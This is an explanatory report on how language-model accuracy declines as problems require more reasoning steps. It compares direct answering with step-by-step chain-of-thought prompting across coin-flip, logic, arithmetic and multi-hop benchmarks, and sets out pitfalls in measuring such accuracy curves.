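# How the accuracy of language models falls as problems need more steps, and what step-by-step instructions change

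## What is being asked, and the terms needed

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, and it answers a question by continuing the text with an answer. Models that reliably solve one-step problems often fail when a problem needs the same kind of step several times, each applied to the result of the one before. How often they fail depends heavily on whether they write out their working before answering. In 2022, researchers found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" was enough to make the large models of the time write out their working.

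A coin problem shows the difficulty simply, because it can be made longer without making any step harder. A coin starts heads up. Ana flips it and Ben leaves it alone. Is it still heads up? No, because one flip has turned it to tails. If Carla then flips it and Dan leaves it alone, the coin is back at heads after four people and two flips. If Eva, Farid and Hugo also flip it and Gita does not, it shows tails after eight people and five flips.

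*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the coin task as a test for language models. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues then built 500 problems with four people each, randomly choosing the names and whether each person flipped the coin. They added a note that "flip" means "reverse", since a coin tossed in the air could land either way. The task requires no knowledge of the world and no arithmetic beyond telling odd from even, so a model's errors probably come from chaining the steps.

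The number of steps in a problem is how many inferences or operations it requires, each using the result of the one before. In the coin problem, a solver who follows the coin from hand to hand takes one step per person. The number depends a little on the method, because a solver could instead count the flips and then check whether the total is odd.

### Three ways to put the question

The text that a user gives a model is the prompt. The model handles it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, used a list of 32,000 for Gopher, the large model that DeepMind built that year. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text of *n* tokens is then a product of such predictions:

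P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

For the coin, what matters is how probable "Yes" is against "No" once the whole story is in place.

In each run of this kind, called a forward pass, the input goes once through all the model's layers, which are stacked stages of calculation, and one new token comes out. The designers fix the number of layers in advance. Gopher had 80, and the smallest model in its family had 8. If Gopher must reply "Yes" or "No" straight after the question, it has the same 80 layers whether the story involves two people or eight. A longer story gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but does not add layers.

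Direct answering puts the model in this position, because it must answer without writing any reasoning first. Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with "The answer (Yes or No) is", so the obvious next word was the answer. Their prompt contained no solved examples, and nobody had trained the model on coin problems. Researchers call this set-up zero-shot.

The prompt can instead end with "Let's think step by step." A large enough model then tends to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer. Kojima and colleagues gave the model the question again, followed by this reasoning and the words "Therefore, the answer (Yes or No) is", and took the answer from what it wrote next. They named the method zero-shot chain of thought because an instruction alone produces the reasoning. In one of their problems, Jen and Giselle flip a coin, while Jeff and Noel do not. OpenAI's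 text-davinci-002, the model they used most, wrote down the state of the coin after each person (heads, tails, heads, heads) and correctly answered that it was still heads up.

The model gave the wrong answer to the problem with Caroline, Demetrius, Fidel and Solomon, in which everyone but Fidel flips the coin. It correctly had the coin at tails after Caroline's turn and at heads after Demetrius's. Then it wrote that Fidel does not flip the coin and that the coin "remains tails up", when it was heads up. It applied Solomon's flip correctly to this wrong position, got heads, and answered yes instead of no. Its only error was at the one step where the coin doesn't change. If the model had answered directly, a reader would have seen only the wrong "Yes".

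A prompt can also include a few solved problems before the new one, which makes it few-shot. If these examples show only answers, the model usually gives only an answer too. If they show worked solutions, it imitates the working. The term "few-shot" covers both cases, so it doesn't indicate whether the model reasons in writing. In one of the worked examples that Wei and colleagues wrote, a coin starts at heads, Maybelle flips it, and Shalonda does not. The solution given is that the coin was flipped once, and one is an odd number, so the coin must now be at tails.

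Worked examples also give the model a method. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the examples in their coin task already contain a perfect solution structure, and that on problems of the same length the model only has to repeat it with new names. The zero-shot version, which has no worked examples, shows more about how a model handles a long problem without being given a method. Kojima and colleagues argue for it for much the same reason.

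Suppose a researcher writes 500 coin problems with two people, 500 with four and 500 with eight, and gives them all to one model. The accuracy-by-steps curve plots the share of correct answers against the number of people. The curve is flat at 100% if the model tracks the coin without error, and stays near 50% if the model has lost track, because a guess between yes and no is right half the time. If the researcher runs the same problems once with direct answering and once with the instruction, there are two curves, and the gap between them at each length is the effect of the instruction.

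### Why larger models did not settle the matter

By 2021, developers could fairly dependably improve a language model by making it larger. Size is usually measured in parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Rae and colleagues tested the effect of size by comparing Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, with the best of the smaller models in its family, none of them above 7.1 billion, on 152 tasks. Gopher's score was more than a quarter better on just over half of the tasks. The gains were smaller in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, and Gopher did worse than a smaller model on high-school mathematics. Rae and colleagues thought it "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs" on some kinds of mathematical and logical task.

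Their comparison sorts tasks by subject, though, which only roughly indicates the number of steps. Wei and colleagues come closer to sorting by steps, because they report separate results for each subset of MAWPS, a collection of school word problems. Problems in the SingleOp subset take one operation, and those in MultiArith take several. The table gives the percentage of problems that two families of Google models solved by direct answering, after a few example problems shown with only their final answers.

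| Model | Parameters | One step (SingleOp) | Several steps (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 36.5 | 8.7 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 73.2 | 7.6 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 41.8 | 4.2 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 87.9 | 7.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 94.1 | 42.2 |

Between 8 and 62 billion parameters, PaLM went from failing most one-step problems to solving nearly nine in ten, but its multi-step score rose by only three points. LaMDA's multi-step score barely changed. Only the largest PaLM improved substantially on multi-step problems, and it still got more than half of them wrong.

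Occasional errors at each step do not explain a gap this large. If the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gets each step right 87.9% of the time, and a MultiArith problem takes as many as four such steps, the model should solve about 60% of the problems (0.879⁴), but it solved 7.3%. The estimate is rough because the two subsets differ in wording as well as length, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. Kojima and colleagues also found that, in zero-shot tests without a chain of thought, larger models did little or no better on multi-step arithmetic.

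The same contrast appears outside arithmetic. When each step looks up a linked fact, researchers call the steps hops. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. A model can correctly state who someone's closest friend is and when that friend was born, yet still miss the question "When was Y's closest friend born?" if it must answer in a single forward pass. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models failed a combined problem when they could solve each part separately. Across the Llama 3 family, the failure rate fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement from 70 billion upward.

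### What is different now

In 2022, users had to ask for a chain of thought, but most leading models now write one without being asked. These are called reasoning models. Their developers trained them, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes), to write a long chain of thought before answering. Given the eight-person coin problem with no added instruction, such a model would normally trace the coin from person to person and then answer.

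Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this text "thinking". According to its technical documentation page *Thinking*, thinking is on by default in every model from Claude 5 onward. Users can get a summary but never the raw text, so an outsider cannot check each line for the kind of slip that spoiled Fidel's turn. The amount of thinking also varies with the request, and a simple request may get none. A model might therefore answer the two-person problems directly and use long chains of thought for the eight-person problems, in which case a curve of accuracy by number of steps would combine results from two different procedures.

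Researchers who want direct answers from current models therefore have to force them, most simply by switching reasoning off where the developer allows it. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 open models and found that accuracy still fell when problems needed more steps. The prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points by listing its connections. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models could name a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time.

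Many commercial models no longer let users turn thinking off. Anthropic still allows it in Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest effort settings, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, report that users can't turn thinking off in the flagship models of three leading developers.

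The other way is to demand the answer first. Ariel and colleagues distinguish two procedures for this that earlier studies tended to conflate. A researcher can *request* a direct answer by telling the model to give only the final answer, or *force* one by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the model off a few tokens later. Requests often fail. Asked to divide 10 by ⅔ and give only the final answer, one Qwen model began by explaining that "to divide by a fraction, you multiply by its reciprocal", and used 84 tokens. Across 29 open-weight models, about a third of the answers were longer than 16 tokens even when the models were explicitly told not to show any working. Some of the extra text only restated the question, but in requested answers to mathematics problems, much of it was reasoning. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed,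 nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answers.

Forcing a direct answer works better than asking for one, but it requires an interface that lets the researcher write the start of the model's reply. Claude Fable 5.1 does not allow this, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and its thinking cannot be turned off. Researchers can only ask such a model to answer without reasoning, so a figure for its "direct" accuracy means little unless they also report how they kept it from reasoning or how often it reasoned anyway.

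Direct answering still matters even though the best models hardly ever do it. One reason is that users pay for every token of thinking and wait while the model writes it. A more basic reason is that each token in a chain of thought also comes from a forward pass, so what a model can work out in a single pass affects how much it can safely put into one written step. If a model can track two people's flips without writing down the result of the first, it can write one line for every two people; otherwise it needs a line for each person.

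This report asks two questions about the coin problem and every problem with the same structure. The first is how accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, both when the model must answer at once and when it writes its steps down. The second is what the instruction to think step by step changes. It might raise accuracy at every number of steps, make the decline more gradual, or only let the model handle more steps before it loses track. For a model that reasons without being asked, the second question includes whether the instruction still changes anything.

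## Measuring how accuracy changes with the number of steps

To plot accuracy against the number of steps, a researcher needs a type of problem that can be made longer, like the coin story, and must use the same prompt at every length. The researcher then has to extract the answer from each response and compare the percentage of correct answers with chance level, the score expected from guessing.

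In the coin problem, guessing gives 50% accuracy however long the story is. In many published tests, the accuracy of guessing varies with the length of the problem, so their curves can change shape for reasons unrelated to the steps themselves.

The method of extracting answers from replies also affects the curve. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on logic problems, using a program that took the last "True", "False" or "Indeterminate" in each reply as the answer. Replies with none of these words were marked wrong. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) excluded replies that its program could not read. If long problems produce more unreadable replies, marking them wrong makes the decline look steeper than excluding them does. The direct-answering scores of 2022 also depended on how researchers extracted the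 answer.

### What counts as a step

Researchers count arithmetic operations, inference rules, hops, or the length of a reference solution. Each of these can mislead.

The operations in a problem do not always depend on one another. Liu and Ran (2026) wrote word problems with two to six operations for *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*. In a six-operation problem, one branch has three operations, another has two, and a final operation combines their results. Only three of the six operations have to happen one after another, compared with two in a two-operation problem, so tripling the number of operations adds just one step to the longest chain.

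The number of inferences a problem needs depends on which rules the researcher allows. Suppose that P implies Q, R implies S, S implies T, and T implies U. Either P or R is true, Q is false, and the question is whether U is true. Since Q is false, P is false, so R is true, and S, T and U follow in turn, which makes five inferences. Patel, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) count four in *Multi-LogiEval* because their list includes a rule that goes directly from "P or R" to "Q or S".

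The number of hops in a question can overstate how many steps a model takes to answer it, because the model may find a shortcut. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" The question has two hops, from the person to a town and from the town to its county. A model answered "Hancock County" after reading one paragraph about Greenfield, Indiana, apparently because the paragraph mentioned a county and the answer had to be one. When the researchers asked where Dismore was born, the model could not answer.

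Two problems with the same rules and depth can have reference solutions of very different lengths, depending on the answer. This can happen even when a computer produces the solutions, which makes their length seem a more objective measure. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) used Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. The model had to decide whether a given statement followed from the program. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest of these problems in about half a second and records its steps. For the deepest problems, the median record was 2.7 times as long when the statement followed as when it did not, because the interpreter can stop at the first missing fact.

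In these problems, depth is the length of the longest path from the statement down to a fact, so it doesn't count the proof's other branches. Between depth 10 and depth 20, the median number of rules rises from 95 to 1,820, and the proof needs all of them. Reading this doubling of depth on the horizontal axis as twice as many steps would underestimate the increase by a factor of nearly ten.

Steps also differ in size between tasks. Chapra and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, three kinds of five-step problem. It solved 98% of the problems about updating seven variables, 58% of those about rearranging a 3×3 grid, and 35% of those about alliances and rivalries among ten agents. One new alliance can change many other relationships, so one step in the alliance task may involve a lot of work. If accuracy falls faster on one task than on another, the reason may simply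 be that the first task's designers chose bigger steps.

### Five depths of logic and a lopsided answer key

Multi-LogiEval, a test by Patel and colleagues, has 1,552 short stories, each with a question that takes one to five steps to answer. In one two-step story, a photographer believes that if she shoots in the golden hours, her photos will win awards. She either shot in the golden hours or focused on rare wildlife, and her latest photos won nothing. The question is whether she focused on rare wildlife.

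The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and then answer yes or no, but no solved examples, so the results are for zero-shot chain of thought. The six models, all since superseded, were GPT-4, ChatGPT, Gemini-Pro, Yi-34B, Orca-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

The stories use three kinds of logic. Propositional logic links whole statements with words such as "if", "or" and "not". First-order logic adds general rules, such as one about every employee of a company. Non-monotonic logic deals with defaults that have exceptions. For example, employees at an office normally get free lunch, but Jim does not. The table gives the six-model averages in per cent, followed by two scores that can be achieved without reasoning.

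| Depth | Problems | Propositional | First-order | Non-monotonic | Random baseline | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 35.6 | 86.6 | 93 |
| 2 | 442 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 41.0 | 67.4 | 79 |
| 3 | 310 | 61.6 | 58.8 | 51.7 | 53.7 | 64 |
| 4 | 280 | 55.8 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 70 |
| 5 | 110 | 43.0 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 83.3 | 91 |

In propositional logic, accuracy falls by half between depth 1 and depth 5, and in first-order logic it falls further. The last two columns suggest that length alone does not explain these drops.

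Patel and colleagues calculate their random baseline as

p_yes² + p_no²

where p_yes and p_no are the shares of problems whose correct answers are "yes" and "no". This is the expected score of someone who guesses "yes" exactly as often as "yes" is correct. It would be 50% at every depth if the answers were evenly split. At depth 5 it is 83.3%, and solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.833 gives p ≈ 0.91. About 100 of the 110 problems therefore have the same answer, and a program that always printed that answer would score about 91%. No model scored above 67% at depth 5 in any of the three logics.

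The more common answer is probably "yes", which is correct for 1,126 of the 1,552 problems. But the published figures aren't quite consistent. If "yes" were more common at every depth, the baselines would imply about 100 more "yes" problems.

The drop in accuracy after depth 3 could come largely from the answer key. Suppose a model gets 40% of the problems with the more common answer right and 90% of the others, at every depth. It would score 58% at depth 3, 55% at depth 4 and 45% at depth 5. The real averages in propositional logic were close to this, at 62%, 56% and 43%. The similarity does not prove that the real models behaved this way, especially since the baselines pool all three logics.

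Some scores suggest that models leaned towards the rarer answer. Orca-2-13B got only 3 of 45 first-order problems right at depth 5 (6.7%). A model that had lost track and guessed at random would get about 50%, however the correct answers were split between the two options.

The rise in accuracy on non-monotonic logic, from 35.6% to 55.8%, has another likely cause. The problems at depth 1 use only default rules, which the models found hard. Each longer problem combines one default pattern with one to four ordinary propositional rules, so the mix of steps changes as the problems grow. Patel and colleagues suggest that the added rules supply supporting evidence. The problems also become less varied, going from eight patterns at depth 1 to a single combination of rules at depth 5, which has 20 problems. These results therefore don't establish that longer default reasoning is easier.

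Those 20 problems, plus 45 in each of the other two logics, make up the 110 at depth 5, the most interesting end of the curve and the one where the accuracy estimates are least certain. If a model solves 20 of 45 problems, or 44%, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 31% to 59%.

Models can still favour one answer when the answer key is balanced, but the bias distorts their total score less. Al-Negheimish and colleagues paired every Prolog program with one statement that follows and one that does not. As depth increased, many models answered "does not follow" more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 statements that followed and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 that did not. Its score was therefore about 47%, close to chance. The same error rates would have given a score of about 11% if 91% of the statements had followed, and about 83%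 if 91% had not.

In the extreme case, every question has the same correct answer. Islam and colleagues gave models chains of up to 128 if-then rules, where the correct answer was always "True". All seven models without special reasoning training scored 100% at the full length. When the researchers inserted a contradiction and counted "Indeterminate" as correct, the same seven models scored almost zero and usually still answered "True". The models may have followed all 128 steps in the original test, but the scores are not evidence of this, because always answering "True" would also have scored 100%. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs balanced answers.

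### More operations or longer numbers

A model can fail a long arithmetic problem by losing track of the steps or by multiplying incorrectly. Liu and Ran built the GSM Arithmetic Benchmark (GSM-AB) to vary the number of operations and the length of the numbers separately. It contains 2,000 word problems, with 100 for each combination of three to six digits and two to six operations. They started with six-digit problems and then substituted shorter numbers, leaving the operations and their order unchanged.

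They tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, with its built-in thinking switched off. The prompt included one solved example, so this is a few-shot test by the usual definition. In one run, the example showed written reasoning, and the model replied with a chain of thought. In another, the example and the reply were Lean programs, which a computer can execute. Each cell in the table gives the number of correct answers out of 100, first with a chain of thought and then with a Lean program.

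| Digits | 2 operations | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 / 100 | 97 / 99 | 89 / 94 | 85 / 93 | 87 / 95 |
| 4 | 95 / 100 | 92 / 98 | 91 / 97 | 80 / 96 | 82 / 98 |
| 5 | 84 / 99 | 71 / 99 | 56 / 95 | 42 / 95 | 31 / 95 |
| 6 | 73 / 100 | 58 / 100 | 51 / 100 | 27 / 97 | 21 / 92 |

Going from two operations to six lowers chain-of-thought accuracy by 12 points with three-digit numbers and by 52 points with six-digit numbers. Testing only the bottom row might lead someone to conclude that the model cannot combine six operations, while testing only the top row would suggest that it nearly always can.

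The Lean results show that most of this model's decline in the bottom row came from arithmetic errors. To write the program, the model still had to work out from the story which quantities to add, subtract or multiply, and in what order, but it didn't have to do the calculation itself. On the hardest problems, it got 92 right with Lean and 21 in prose, so it worked out the structure of at least 71 problems that it got wrong in prose.

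That does not hold for Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model that Liu and Ran also trained to write Lean. Between two and four operations, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 44.0%, while the share of its programs that ran fell only from 98.3% to 96.3%. Most of the added failures were programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. The model may have mistranslated the story or made a mistake in a calculation inside the program, but the executor did not cause these failures.

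Even this design does not completely separate the number of operations from the size of the numbers. The product of two six-digit numbers has eleven or twelve digits, and a later multiplication may make it longer, so additional operations also bring larger numbers. The style of the stories changes with the number of operations, and so does the model that wrote many of them. Liu and Ran also kept a problem only if a model could solve it, which removes badly worded problems but may also remove difficult ones. Of 196 additional candidates with six operations, 95 passed. The real decline in accuracy could therefore be somewhat steeper than the table shows.

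### Distracting text, long inputs and cut-off replies

Problems with more steps usually take more words to state, and some tests also give them more misleading text. Yun and colleagues built CRiT-QA by taking existing multi-hop questions, replacing the facts with invented ones so that models could not answer from memory, and adding false trails. Each question gets one false trail per hop, and each trail branches off from the true one at a different hop. A two-hop question therefore has up to three misleading paragraphs, and a four-hop question has up to ten.

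GPT-4o answered 43.8% of the two-hop questions correctly, 36.7% of the three-hop questions and 31.9% of the four-hop questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 45% correctly at both two and three hops, and 40.7% at four. Questions with more hops also had more traps, so these results reflect the effects of both.

Removing the traps raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 47.7% to 50.9%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 19.3% to 24.8%. These scores combine questions of all lengths, so they don't show how much of the drop between two and four hops comes from the traps. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the traps in place, so even the overall effect is uncertain.

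In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, accuracy generally fell as the number of distracting rules rose to 20. Lengthening the prompts without adding such rules had little effect. Qwen3-32B scored 75.7% on the longer prompts and 76.7% on the original short ones.

In the main test on the Prolog problems, the median input grew from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. Depth and input length had a correlation of 0.97, so the data could not show which of them caused the decline in accuracy. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore wrote 50 new programs and asked about statements at several depths within each one, so that depth varied while the input stayed the same.

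At depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact, four open models averaged 99% on the original short inputs and 86% on the new ones, which had a median length of 2,604 tokens. At depth 10, the inputs in the two tests were nearly equal in length, and the models scored 70% and 68%. From depth 0 to depth 10, accuracy fell 29 points when the inputs grew and 17 points when the researchers fixed their length, so more than half of the decline remained. However, most of a long program is irrelevant to a shallow question, so this test does not separate the effect of length from that of distraction.

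A longer input may also change how much the model writes. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a few hundred tokens of unrelated text could shorten the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and longer additions cut it by half. On a sample of 30 competition math problems, accuracy fell as a result, mostly on the medium and hard ones. If long inputs shorten reasoning on problems that need more of it, the accuracy curve will bend down for a reason that has little to do with the difficulty of any step.

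Limits on reply length also affect measured accuracy. In the Prolog tests, the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before giving an answer, even at depth 10 with a limit of about 82,000 tokens. Islam and colleagues excluded such cases from their scores, along with inputs that were too long for the model's settings. As a result, Phi-4-reasoning-plus's perfect score on 128-step chains is based on only 3 of 20 problems. The score would have been 15% if they had counted the other 17 as failures. Arguments over puzzle tests have also depended on whether to count unfinished replies as failures.

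### When a second hop made no difference

Accuracy does not always fall when problems need more steps. In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) showed nine models photographs and asked about the positions of objects in them. They compared accuracy on 385 questions that involved one spatial relation and 509 "multi-hop" questions that involved more than one. On average, accuracy was about two percentage points higher on the multi-hop questions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 74.8% on the single-relation questions and 81.5% on the multi-hop ones, but a version of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B with extra training on such questions fell from 83.4% to 80.9%.

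Sousa and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is recognizing each relation correctly, and that combining relations adds little to it. This is plausible, because a model that misjudges whether the bread is to the right of the knife will answer wrongly whether or not the question involves a second relation. The study also covers a narrow range, mostly comparing questions with one relation to questions with two. The researchers had picked the longest questions available, so even the questions with one relation may not have been especially easy.

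The models may also have used shortcuts. One question was whether there are any kittens to the right of a piece of bread that is to the right of a knife. The photograph contains birds but no kittens, so a model can answer "no" without locating the knife or the bread. In several replies, the models noted that there were no kittens anywhere. Most of the models were also better at questions whose answer was "yes". GPT-5.4 got 80% of those right but only 59% of the others, so a slightly different mix of answers in the two groups could produce a two-point gap by itself.

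### What a clean measurement needs

Although the coin problem is close to an ideal test, half of the stories at every length should end on heads, and the researcher should report accuracy for heads and tails separately. The results would then distinguish a model that answers "no" more often as the stories get longer from one that guesses.

To separate the effect of more steps from that of longer input, the researcher can pad the shorter stories to the length of the longest with sentences unrelated to the coin. The padding may distract the model, so the researcher should also test an unpadded set. If accuracy falls equally in both, input length is probably not the cause. For arithmetic, the equivalent precaution is to keep every number small, including the intermediate results. For questions about linked facts, the researcher can delete one necessary fact and check whether the model still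 gives the expected answer. Yun and colleagues removed all the text, and both models they tested this way scored zero. This rules out answers from memory but not shortcuts within the text.

The number of problems at each length matters more than the total number of problems. With 20 problems, a score of 70% has a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 86%. With 500, the interval runs from about 66% to 74%, which is narrow enough to tell a gradual decline from random variation. Reports should count replies that hit a limit separately, so that readers can work out the score with and without them.

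A comparison of two prompts should also test the model on every problem with both. The comparison then depends on the problems that the model solves with one prompt but not the other. Liu and Ran compared Python and Lean programs this way on 500 problems. Python alone succeeded on 16 and Lean alone on 14, so neither language had a detectable advantage. Making the same count with and without "Let's think step by step", separately for each number of steps, would show whether the instruction helps more as problems get longer.

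## Accuracy when the model must answer at once

When a model cannot write out its reasoning, its accuracy usually falls steeply within the first few steps. The number of steps at which the fall begins varies a lot between tasks. Detkov and colleagues switched off reasoning in 15 open models and found that two-step problems were easy for them in one test, but that the same models got most two-step problems wrong in another.

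### A random network and a chain of facts

The first test uses the random networks described earlier, whose points have two-letter names. The prompt lists the connections in the form "AB-CD, YE-LY" and then asks for one point that is, for example, exactly two hops from AB by the shortest route. Suppose AB connects to CD and YE, and CD connects to YE and LY. LY is a correct answer, but YE is not, because it connects directly to AB.

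DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly named a point two hops away in 9% to 40% of cases, and a point three hops away in 12% to 24%. By a rough calculation, the three-hop results are no better than chance. Each point has three connections on average, so in a network of 55 points, about 8 are exactly two hops from the start and about 13 are three hops away. A random pick would therefore be right about 14% of the time at two hops and 25% at three.

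The other questions about these networks gave similar results. When models were asked whether a particular point lay at a given distance, accuracy fell from at least 93% at one hop to between 49% and 56% at three, which is close to chance. Models listed all the direct neighbours correctly 71% to 100% of the time, but listed the full two-hop set correctly at most 12% of the time. Counting the points was hard even at one hop (43% to 69%), so the number of hops only partly explains the low counting scores at two hops. The other 12 models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

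The second test uses chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database. The question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" has two hops, from the film to Steven Spielberg and from Spielberg to 1946. Detkov and colleagues collected 200 chains of each length from one to six hops, using relations with a single answer, such as director, father or birth year. They dropped chains with an obvious shortcut, such as a direct link in Wikidata between the first and third items.

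In one version, the prompt contains all the necessary facts, along with 16 other chains of facts that use the same relations. Every person and thing has an invented name, so the model can't answer from memory. All three model families answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. Kimi's accuracy then fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, and each extra hop removed a larger share of the remaining accuracy than the one before. Picking the end of one of the 17 chains at random would be right about 6% of the time. DeepSeek had fallen to that level by five hops and Nemotron by six.

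In another version, the model sees only the question and has to remember the facts. The researchers counted a chain only if the model could answer each of its links as a separate question. Even so, accuracy was 37% to 64% at two hops and at most 12% from four hops onward. In a four-hop chain, the model must use one fact to find the next three times. If the best model had succeeded 64% of the time at each of these steps, it would have scored about 26%, more than twice what any model achieved. Accuracy therefore falls further on longer chains than repeated two-hop failures would explain.

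Models scored highest on long chains in a third version, which gave the facts in the prompt with real names. Accuracy at six hops was 36% to 71%, compared with 4% to 29% with invented names and 2% to 6% from memory alone. In the third version, the models could use both the prompt and their memory. A familiar name at the start may also have made some of the 17 endings more plausible than others, in which case the model would not have had to follow every link.

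### Why two hops can be easy or hard

The same models scored 100% on two-hop chains in the prompt and at most 40% on two-hop questions about the network. One difference is that a film in the chain test has one director, while a point in the network has about three neighbours, any of which could be the next step. To list or count the points two hops away, a model has to search every branch and exclude the starting point and its direct neighbours.

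Naming a single point takes less work. A model that followed any two connections, even back to AB, would still be right roughly 60% of the time, because few points in such a sparse network are both a neighbour's neighbour and a direct neighbour. The best of the three models reached only 40%, so ruling out nearer points can't be the main difficulty there. The main difficulty may be choosing a branch. A fact chain has one item in the middle, but the network question has several possible ones and doesn't specify which to use. A model that answers at once has to settle on one without writing it down, whereas reasoning in writing would let it note one neighbour and continue from there.

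Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a network that the model can solve without such a search. Several arms of equal length run out from a centre. The prompt lists the connections in shuffled order, and the model has to name the first point on the arm that leads to a given end point. If the model works back from that end point, it has only one way to go at each stage. With three points on each arm, it must trace back two connections, and each additional point adds one.

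Guessing among *k* arms succeeds 1/*k* of the time, so the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A perfect model scores 1 and a guessing model scores 0. The table shows average scores across networks with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms, with 100 networks of each. Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning. The last column shows its scores after three solved examples that gave only the answers.

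| Points on each arm | Connections to trace back | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-5.4, zero-shot | GPT-5.4, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 5 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

Without branches, GPT-5.4 could nearly always trace back two connections. This fits the idea that branching made the random networks hard, although GPT-5.4 may simply be better at such problems than the models that Detkov and colleagues tested. Removing the branches does not make the task easy for every model, since Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, had an average skill of only 0.23 at two connections.

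The size of the network does not explain the decline. GPT-4o had a skill of 0.57 on a network of 31 points, with ten arms of three points each, but was close to guessing on a network of only 13 points, with two arms of six.

Xu and colleagues put GPT-5.4's zero-shot limit at five points per arm, but their strict test counts a result only if guessing would produce it less than once in 100,000 tries. With ten arms of six points, GPT-5.4 was right about 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so it probably retained some ability at that length. By eight points, its average skill was about zero.

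The solved examples raised the model's skill at six points from 0.19 to 0.63, even though they contained no reasoning to imitate and the model had the same layers to work with. A low zero-shot score therefore doesn't prove that a model can't do the calculation in one pass. The model may instead have failed to use a suitable method when given only the question.

Logic problems labelled with the same depth can also require different amounts of work. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, calculated which steps every solution to a problem must include. In ProofWriter, a collection of logic problems, those labelled depth 5 require about five steps, almost all of which occur in every solution. In FLD×2, another collection, problems with the same label have solutions of about three steps on average, and only about two of those occur in every solution. A model could therefore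 do better at "depth 5" on FLD×2 than on ProofWriter without being any better at chaining steps.

Wording can greatly affect accuracy even when the steps are identical. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld renames its objects and actions. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions have the same solution lengths and the same unavoidable actions. Yet the accuracy of models that predate o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell from as much as 62.6% on the original to under 5% on the renamed version. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't determine difficulty, and a limit found on one task can't be assumed to apply to another.

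### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues gave the failure to combine known facts a name in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those whose parts it can answer separately:

gap = 1 − (parts and combined question all right) / (parts all right)

Suppose a model knows both facts needed for each of 50 questions but answers only 30 of those questions correctly. Its gap is 40%, the share it gets wrong. The calculation excludes questions that need a fact the model doesn't know, so missing facts cannot explain the gap.

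"Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models" tested models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics. Larger models knew more of the single facts, but their ability to combine facts did not improve as quickly, and the gap between the two did not shrink. This was surprising because larger models were getting better at most things at the time.

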